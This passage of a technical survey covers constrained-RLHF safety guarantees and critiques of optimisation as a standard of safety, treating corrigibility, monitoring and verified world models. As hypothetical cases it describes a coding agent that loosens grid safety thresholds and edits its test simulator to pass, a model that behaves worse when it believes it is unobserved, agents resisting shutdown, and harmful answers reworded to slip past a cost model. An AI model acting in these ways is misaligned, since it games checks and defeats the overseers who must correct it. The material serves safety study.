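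However, best-of-N does not sample from π_λ. In the three-answer example, a limit of 5% sets λ to 1.38, and π_λ gives the harmful answer exactly 5% of the time. But the harmful answer still has the highest combined score at that λ (1.62, against 1 for the useful answer), so best-of-10 returns it whenever it is among the ten samples, which happens 9.6% of the time. The rejection procedure described earlier would sample from π_λ.

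LARA's bound on the error in λ is also small only with a great deal of data. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers λ up to 1, the term that depends on the number of responses falls to 0.1 only with about 240 million responses per prompt. The method worked far better than the bound suggests. For two models with three billion parameters, the estimated λ placed best-of-N at the cost limit. On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-N with this λ had the best trade-off among the methods that leave the model unchanged, though Safe RLHF did better.

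### Testing the finished model

The methods above are designed so that training produces a model within the cost limit. HC-RLHF, Chittepu and colleagues' method from the first section, checks the finished model on held-out prompts, so its guarantee does not depend on duality, convergence or what the network can represent. It is the strongest guarantee considered here for expected cost.

The test computes an upper confidence limit from the m held-out costs:

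average cost + t · (standard deviation)/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the accepted failure rate. During training, the method aims for a stricter limit so that the candidate is likely to pass. The formula is exact only if the average of the costs follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when harm is rare and severe. Suppose 99% of responses have a cost of −0.1 and 1% have a cost of 12. The true average is 0.021, which is over a limit of zero. A test on 200 responses has a 13% chance of including none of the costly ones. Every measured cost is then −0.1, the standard deviation is zero and the model passes, so a δ of 10% does not hold.

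Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which holds for any costs within a known range. With costs between −0.1 and 12, δ = 0.1 and 4,000 responses, it adds 0.21 to the measured average. No model could pass, because even a perfect one averages −0.1. A perfect model would need about 17,000 responses to pass.

In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. By the 3/n rule, this is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, so the result agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of it. The researchers also tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the last two. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF more harmless than Safe RLHF on 46 of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29.

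The guarantee covers one run. If a developer keeps training new candidates until one passes, and each unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe candidates passes is 65%. Returning no model also counts as safe in the proof, but a developer who then falls back on the original model is using one that has not passed the test.

### High confidence in a learned cost

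Every guarantee so far applies to a cost model's scores. In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified about 86% of test responses correctly, but as with a reward model, test accuracy can overstate how well a cost model restrains a policy. Suppose the harmful answer in the three-answer example has two versions. The plain version has a 0.9% probability under the reference model, and the cost model catches it. A reworded version has a 0.1% probability, and the cost model gives it a cost of 0. The cost model then catches 90% of the harmful answers that the reference model gives.

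At β = 0.5 and a limit of 1%, the constrained optimum gives the plain version of the harmful answer 1.0% of the time and the reworded version 7.6% of the time. The policy meets the limit exactly, although 8.6% of its answers are harmful. No value of λ brings the share of harmful answers below 7.7%. Given enough test responses, HC-RLHF would certify a policy just inside the limit with any desired confidence.

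The zero point of the cost scale can also be arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the predicted comparisons unchanged but could make a model that passes at a limit of zero fail. Someone has to check separately what a given limit means in terms of harmful answers.

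Pandit and colleagues object to comparisons for a different reason. In their example, a safe response always loses to an even safer one, whose cost is −0.9. With five responses, they count about two comparisons for each safety label, and the safe response's cost rises to 0.1, which marks it as unsafe. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both responses' safety labels in every comparison. The safe response then has one label per comparison, and its cost settles at −0.45, which correctly marks it as safe.

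Pandit and colleagues' experimental evidence is more persuasive. The Safe RLHF cost model gave a high cost to a harmless reply that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith, apparently because it mentioned lock-picking. Instead of using this cost model, Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. Experts then reviewed the trained language model's responses to 1,000 prompts.

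| Cost model | Responses it passed | Of these, unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| Pandit and colleagues | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The new cost model rejects far fewer good answers, but about one in sixteen of the answers it passes is still unsafe. The experts' labels can also be wrong, since raters can share a bias or miss what happened.

### The case for separate scores

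The constrained optimum is KL-optimal for the reward r̂ − λc, so a developer who guessed λ correctly could reach it without imposing an explicit constraint. Supporters of constraints reply that nobody can reliably guess λ. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues that a penalty that is too large discourages exploration, that one that is too small permits hazards, and that a limit is a more natural way to state a safety requirement.

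In the three-answer example, if developers doubled all the rewards and kept λ at 2.21, the harmful answer's probability would rise from 1% to 37%. A limit of 1% would still mean the same thing, and recalculating λ would bring the probability back to 1%. Dai and colleagues tested seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as adjusting λ during training. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right λ would have done equally well, so the advantage of adjusting λ may be that it finds a value that a coarse search misses.

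Separate scores also make disagreements easier to locate. An auditor can ask whether the cost model agrees with experts, whether the policy meets the limit, and whether the limit is acceptable, and each question needs different evidence. Raters also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

An audit is less informative if it reuses the cost model from training. Pandit and colleagues report that their model answered 106 of 120 new jailbreak prompts safely, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but the scores came from their own cost model. Human judges, who compared answers to a larger set of prompts, preferred their model for harmlessness by a smaller margin, 677 to 455. Changing the judge may not be enough if the new one doesn't separate harmlessness from helpfulness. In the LARA experiments,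 GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separate reward and cost models, and its ratings of best-of-N barely changed with λ.

### Limiting the bad cases

As with the earlier bounds, the average can be within the limit while some responses are disastrous, even if the cost model is perfect. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *safety compensation*. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so a very cautious answer to one prompt offsets an unsafe answer to another. One of the paper's experiments began with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the usual constraint made the model no safer, because it already satisfied the constraint.

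The next table compares two models with the same average cost. The first gives responses with a cost of −0.1 in 99% of cases and 9 in the other 1%. The second always gives responses with a cost of −0.009.

| Measure | Rare disasters | Uniform cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| Responses with a cost above zero | 1% | 0% |
| Average of max(c, 0) | 0.09 | 0 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of responses | 1.72 | −0.009 |

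Both models satisfy a limit of zero on the average cost. Peng and colleagues instead penalise the average of max(c, 0), so safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues apply the same function to the average cost. This has no effect on either model, because both averages are below zero. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, their penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses in cases where the usual constraint did not.

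They prove that this formulation is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe, provided λ can grow without limit. At any finite λ, the KL-optimal policy still gives an unsafe response some probability if the reference model does (0.03% in the last row of the earlier table). The Slater condition fails here because the average of max(c, 0) can never be below zero.

The last measure in the table is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst cases. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) aims to control many such measures at once by making the trained policy's costs *stochastically smaller* than the reference model's, meaning that the trained policy is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. If this holds, CVaR is no worse than the reference model's, and neither is any other average that gives more weight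 to higher costs. In the three-answer example, the trained policy would have to give the harmful answer at most 1% of the time. The standard is relative, so if the reference model causes rare disasters, the trained policy is allowed to cause them too.

The paper's method, RAD, trains on a weaker condition. It ranks each policy's costs from lowest to highest and compares them position by position. It then adds up only the gaps where the trained policy's cost is lower, and requires the total to reach a chosen minimum. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 0, and the trained policy has a cost of −1 99% of the time and 9 the other 1%. The total is 0.99, which satisfies a minimum of 0.5 even though the worst 1% of costs rose from 0 to 9. The paper acknowledges that this total does not establish the property on its own. Putting all the weight on the worst 1% would rule out this case,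 and limiting the gaps where the trained policy's cost is higher would test the property directly. In the paper's experiments, RAD improved harmlessness over Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench, a separate test of harmful requests, and remained competitive on helpfulness.

Tail measures also need more data. In a test with 4,000 responses, only 40 determine the average cost of the worst 1%.

A limit on each response is easier to enforce when the model is used than through training. Pandit and colleagues' training objective controls only the average harm, but they also propose a version of best-of-N that limits the harm of each response. It subtracts λ · max(c − d, 0) from each candidate's reward, where c is the candidate's harm score and d is the limit, and picks the candidate with the highest result. If at least one candidate is within the limit, and λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the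 maximum reward, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. With ten candidates, over 90% of responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

A developer could get an even simpler guarantee by discarding every response whose cost is over the limit, sampling again, and refusing if nothing passes. No response over the limit would then reach a user, whatever λ was and however badly training went. But the filter would miss any harmful response that the cost model scores within the limit. In the example with two versions of the harmful answer, filtering the unconstrained policy's responses would remove every plain version, but 7.7% of the answers that users receive would still be harmful.

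## Is meeting an objective the right standard of safety?

Some critics reject meeting an objective as the standard of safety. They argue that a high score in training does not determine what a model does elsewhere, that preferences are the wrong thing to satisfy, that strong optimisation turns small errors into catastrophes, and that nobody can align a system with every human value at once.

### What a high score leaves open

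The formula for the KL-optimal policy applies to every prompt that has a reward. But the objective J averages over the training prompts, so two policies that agree on those prompts have the same J, however much they differ on other prompts.

Suppose every training prompt about blood thinners mentions warfarin. A model that has learned to warn about dangerous drug combinations earns the same reward as one that has learned to mention bleeding whenever the word "warfarin" appears. If a user takes apixaban, another blood thinner, the second model gives no warning. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) describes how, even if developers specify the right objective, a model may learn a different one that correlates with it during training.

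Adding a few prompts of the missing kind may not fix this. J is an average, so a failure on one prompt in 10,000 barely changes it.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training is unlikely to produce agents that primarily value reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose, for example, reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Reward determines how training changes the network, but the resulting network may pursue the pizza or something else. A later note limits the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the environment. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the success metric that guides learning from the states that an agent acts to bring about. If learning stops before deployment, the metric no longer corrects the agent's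 behaviour.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Whether reward is the target also depends on what developers deploy. A best-of-N system scores candidate responses for every user query, so it selects for the proxy reward regardless of what its language model has learned.

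Defenders of the theorem can correctly reply that optimality concerns the probabilities of responses and requires no claim about goals. If a policy matched the optimum on every prompt, it would not matter what the network had learned to pursue. But developers can test only some prompts, and they have to infer how the policy would respond to the rest.

That inference is harder if a model can tell tests from ordinary use. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 95% of test cases, and may behave worse when it suspects nothing. If a test of 1,000 cases finds no harm, only about 50 of those cases show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit of 6% on the harm rate instead of 0.3%.

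*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, distinguishes audits before deployment from monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Monitoring partly answers this criticism because it examines the responses users receive. The filter at the end of the previous section works the same way on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, although its cost model may be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts.

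### Preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify four assumptions behind most alignment work and object to each.

| Assumption | Objection | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People choose roughly as if they were maximising a reward function. | They depart from this systematically, and some of their values share no common scale. | Models of limited human reasoning, and rankings with gaps |
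| Rational agents maximise expected utility. | Rationality does not require it, and the theory does not identify which preferences are acceptable. | Tool-like systems with only locally consistent preferences |
| Aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences. | Preferences change and conflict across contexts. | The standards of a good assistant |
| Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. | Combined preferences may not track welfare or what is morally acceptable. | Different norms for different systems, agreed by the people affected |

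The first assumption includes the Bradley-Terry model. A common generalisation makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(s · r), where r is the reward of the chosen option and s is the choice sharpness from an earlier section. If a rater chooses A over B 73% of the time, this fits A's reward being 1 higher than B's with s = 1. It also fits A's reward being 1 lower with s = −1, which describes someone who tends to choose what they like less. Developers rule out this absurd explanation by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer, because the comparisons don't rule it out.

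Values without a common scale raise a different problem. Suppose one treatment prolongs life, another preserves mental clarity, and a patient can't rank either above the other, even if the first is improved to give one more week of life. If the two treatments had equal rewards, the extra week would make the first one better. The Bradley-Terry model would represent the patient's choices as a nearly even split with or without the extra week, just as it would for two treatments that hardly differ. Training a policy on that split gives it no information that the choice is serious and should be left to the patient.

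People may also prefer things that don't benefit them. Laukkonen and colleagues cite preferences for flattery over truth and quick answers over understanding. They call for *positive alignment*, in which systems actively support human flourishing while remaining safe. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that interacting with AI changes people's preferences, so developers should govern that influence instead of treating preferences as fixed.

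For example, a student may value an explanation at 1 and a bare answer at 0.5 but, after a term of bare answers, value a bare answer at 1.2 and an explanation at 0.3. If the reward is the student's satisfaction at the time, and the system plans over many terms, the optimal policy is to give bare answers and let the student come to prefer them. The theorem takes the reward as given, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the student's original or later preferences count.

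The best reply is that r̂ can represent something other than what people like. Developers could ask raters whether an answer meets the professional standards of a pharmacist, and the same optimality formula would apply. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves say that preference-based methods are not technically tied to any particular value system. This reply works when a single score can represent the raters' judgements under that standard. It does not help with the patient's choice between treatments, where a good answer might have to explain both and leave the decision open.

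The criticism is weaker for safety in the narrow sense of preventing harm. Laukkonen and colleagues present their programme as a complement to harm prevention, which they say has clearer criteria for success. They report that the rate at which language models refuse harmful requests has risen from almost zero to over 97%. They also warn that an AI system promoting flourishing could become paternalistic. But they point out that standards of harm also reflect values. A model that refuses to help build a bomb, which is uncontroversial, may still be allowed to help optimise a factory farm despite ethical objections.

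### Small errors under strong optimisation

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when the code passes simulation tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise the reward and increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

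Their theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes. A random policy is fairly safe because it is too incompetent to do much damage, whereas an expert pursuing an arbitrary reward is dangerous. A catastrophe occurs when the true reward falls below a threshold t, set between the values of these two policies.

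Let m be the average true reward when the agent pursues the best arbitrary reward function, σ the standard deviation of that true reward, and p the highest chance that a capable agent can bring about any single outcome, averaged over environments. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · KL(t ‖ m + σ/2)

bits of information about the true reward. The KL divergence here compares two coins that land heads with the stated probabilities. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are unrelated to what the agent can attain.

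If t is 0.5, m + σ/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the requirement is about 2.3 billion bits. A comparison carries at most one bit, so meeting the requirement with comparisons alone would take billions of them. But 2.3 billion bits is less than 300 megabytes, much smaller than the 14 gigabytes occupied by a reward model with seven billion 16-bit parameters. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement, terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. For the requirement to reach one terabyte per outcome, m + σ/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 8 trillion, which leaves almost no room for variation among the bad outcomes.

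A second theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of outcomes that share the same reward, so p refers to groups. If one group, such as all the outcomes in which the grid runs normally, is almost always attainable, p is close to 1 and the requirement falls to about 2 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays small, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

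Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether a strict test could exclude every dangerous proxy. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if unlimited optimisation drives the true value to its minimum, for every starting distribution that covers all states and every optimiser that fits their definition. They prove the following:

- In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that tolerates disagreement on even one state. If people consider some states perfect and assign at least three different values overall, the test must tolerate disagreement on one more state than the number of perfect ones.
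- In a continuous, bounded world, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that limits how often the values differ by more than a set amount, unless the limit is zero.
- A proxy can respond to everything people care about and still make the wrong trade-offs. Optimisation can then lead to the worst state on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where improving one attribute means worsening another.

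In the paper's railway example, two trains approach a junction. People value the four switch settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. The proxy gives the crash a value of 1 and is otherwise correct. One of the optimisers in the paper has the same formula as the KL-optimal policy, with 1/β as its optimising power. Suppose the reference model causes a crash one time in a million and chooses the other three settings equally often.

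| Policy | Probability of a crash | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | 6.2% | 0.84 |
| Optimum at β = 0.005 | 99.9% | 0.00 |

The theorem describes what happens as β approaches zero. At β = 0.1, the same proxy is beneficial.

This difference matters for the continuous case too. The proof adds a thin spike to the proxy at the state people value least. A thin enough spike can pass the test, however strict it is. But at a fixed β, thinner spikes do less harm, because the KL-optimal policy can raise the probability of any region only by a limited factor, as an earlier section showed. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked proxy isn't particularly natural and that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely they are. They recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as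 quantilisers.

Marklund and colleagues prove directly that limited optimisation can help. They consider the policy that maximises expected proxy reward minus a KL penalty, whose strength is set by β, with the best uninformed policies as the reference. However tightly the proxy's information is limited, there is some proxy and some β for which this policy earns a higher true reward than the reference policies, provided that some reference policies sometimes do better than others. This fits the earlier rule that true reward rises while it covaries with the proxy.

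The theorem does not determine which β developers should use. Its reference policy is also harmless largely because it contains no information about the environment, whereas a language model has learned a great deal about the world. The catastrophe results therefore do not apply to a policy kept close to a trustworthy reference model, but they are relevant to training with a very small penalty or none. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far the results apply to models with frozen parameters, which may not optimise any objective while in use. They also note that restricting optimisation gives up some of the benefits of a capable system, and suggest continually learning people's preferences as a possible alternative.

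### Too many values

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation. N agents, human and artificial, start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives. They succeed if, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates of each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi's lower bound states that some problems require on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

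bits, even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power.

The lower bound has the factor M because each objective in the proof has its own inputs, so learning about one does not help with another. For one person and one AI system, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 5.6 bits per objective. A thousand objectives need at least 5,600 bits, or about 700 characters of text. The lower bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if every possible situation has its own unrelated standard.

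The factor N² is doubtful. The proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. In the proof's example, each agent holds a number, and all of them have to estimate a scaled sum. For 100 agents, this method gives about 27,600 bits. But the agents could pass a rounded running total down a line and send the final total back, which takes 198 messages of 21 bits, or about 4,200 bits.

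Nayebi also gives upper bounds, which grow with the number of possible situations. A hundred yes-or-no features produce about 10³⁰ situations. For just two agents with limited computing power and one objective, he calculates a number of steps with 26 billion digits. This is an upper limit for one procedure, not a minimum for all procedures. The example also has only one possible situation, so the agents agree before they exchange any messages.

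The bounds support Nayebi's advice to choose few objectives and restrict the range of tasks. He adds that models trained on human writing may start with beliefs close to people's, which would make agreement easier. Defenders of preference training can also reply that real values overlap, so a comparison about one drug can teach a model something about another.

### Corrigibility as a narrower aim

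An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown. Soares and colleagues (2015) define a corrigible agent as one that shuts down when asked, does not prevent people from pressing the off switch or try to press it itself, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes corrigibility as a small set of aims that does not require agreement on all of ethics.

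Nayebi's agent can propose an action and wait for approval, act without approval, or shut itself down. It receives separate scores for waiting, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. The scores are weighted by priority, so success at the task cannot outweigh a violation of the safety aims. Nayebi proves that, with this scoring, every optimal policy in a one-round game meets the definition except for its condition on successors, which needs more than one round.

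Nayebi contrasts his five scores with a single reward, which he proves cannot guarantee corrigibility when the agent can tamper with its reward and some catastrophic states earn high reward. However, he adds the five scores with finite weights, so his agent still maximises one number, and the protection comes from which violations lower that number.

Another theorem allows for errors in planning and scoring. In one round, the probability of a violation is at most C times the sum of the agent's planning shortfall and four times the largest error in the combined score. C is smaller when the weights leave wider safety margins. Suppose the weights are 252, 102, 101, 100 and 1, task rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the mildest irreversible change scores −0.1. C is then 0.14. If planning is perfect, the bound is 31% when every score is accurate to within 0.001, and it exceeds 100% when the errors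 are 0.01.

Nayebi's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories. The average error can be small even when the error in a rare case is large, as the three-answer example showed for rewards. Nayebi accepts that the remaining risk lies in data coverage and generalisation.

The theorem for many rounds covers only very short-sighted agents. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the maximum total score in a round, where γ is the weight of a reward one step ahead relative to an immediate one. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while the rules for spacing the weights make the maximum total score more than 4.5 times that weight. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, so a reward three steps ahead must count for less than a thousandth of an immediate one.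 Since the safety scores concern single steps, a proof for more far-sighted agents may be possible.

Nayebi also bounds the gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the agent commits no violations, the bound allows up to a 99.6% chance that this loss exceeds 0.9 within 100 rounds.

An agent can also meet a formal definition of corrigibility without being safe. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that provably meets the corrigibility conditions of Soares and colleagues but is less corrigible than its designers would like. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can leave people worse off. To show that his design benefits them, he assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever the available evidence suggests its action would do more harm than shutting it down. That assumption is hardest to meet when the overseer sees only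 part of what the agent did.

Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent that attackers may have modified will ever violate corrigibility, although proofs about particular agents are still possible. He recommends checking behaviour over a limited number of steps. Auditors who check by sampling can put an upper limit on the chance of a violation but cannot show that it is zero.

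### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proving that a system's behaviour is safe rather than optimal. Its approach has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states what must or must not happen, and a *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The system doesn't have to be optimal, so a successful proof holds even if training is unfinished.

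The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that, in the model, a controller fails at most once in a million runs of 100 steps. If the model's predictions can be wrong by 0.001 per step, measured by total variation distance, the real failure rate could be nearly 10%. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the world model include more possible effects than are likely to occur, where feasible. A guarantee that holds for all of these effects remains valid despite some mistakes about which ones will occur.

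*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The agents would measure the error between the two and correct it as they gain experience. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to use. Mistakes can also enter through observations, memory, evaluation, feedback and the execution of actions, and persist through later updates.

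An agent can meet its specification and still be unsafe. If the specification for the electricity grid only limits the number of outages, a verifier could correctly approve the agent that loosened the safety thresholds. One advantage of a specification over a reward is that it only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes, not rank the acceptable ones. Experts can check a rule such as "the pump never delivers more than this dose", but a rule that no answer may mislead a patient is harder to check, because it requires a model of how patients interpret text and a definition of "mislead" that a verifier can apply.

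### The theorem as one premise

Defenders of formal guarantees don't have to claim that a theorem is enough to establish safety. Nayebi concludes that practical oversight must restrict the class of agents, accept statistical guarantees, or combine incentives with detection and response. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise think that being able to align a system with its developers' intentions is a necessary foundation for broader aims.

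In a safety argument, an optimality theorem can help to locate a fault. If a trained model matches the KL-optimal policy and still gives harmful answers, more training on the same objective won't help, and developers have to change the reward, the reference model or β. But the theorem doesn't make the argument's other premises more certain. If the argument also depends on four empirical premises, each with up to a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 20%, even though the theorem is proved.

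Safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a trained model gives one harmful answer in 100, and a monitor misses one harmful answer in ten. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the model's failures, one answer in 1,000 is harmful and gets through. But if the monitor uses the same cost model as training, and the remaining harmful answers are those the cost model scores as safe, the monitor catches none of them.
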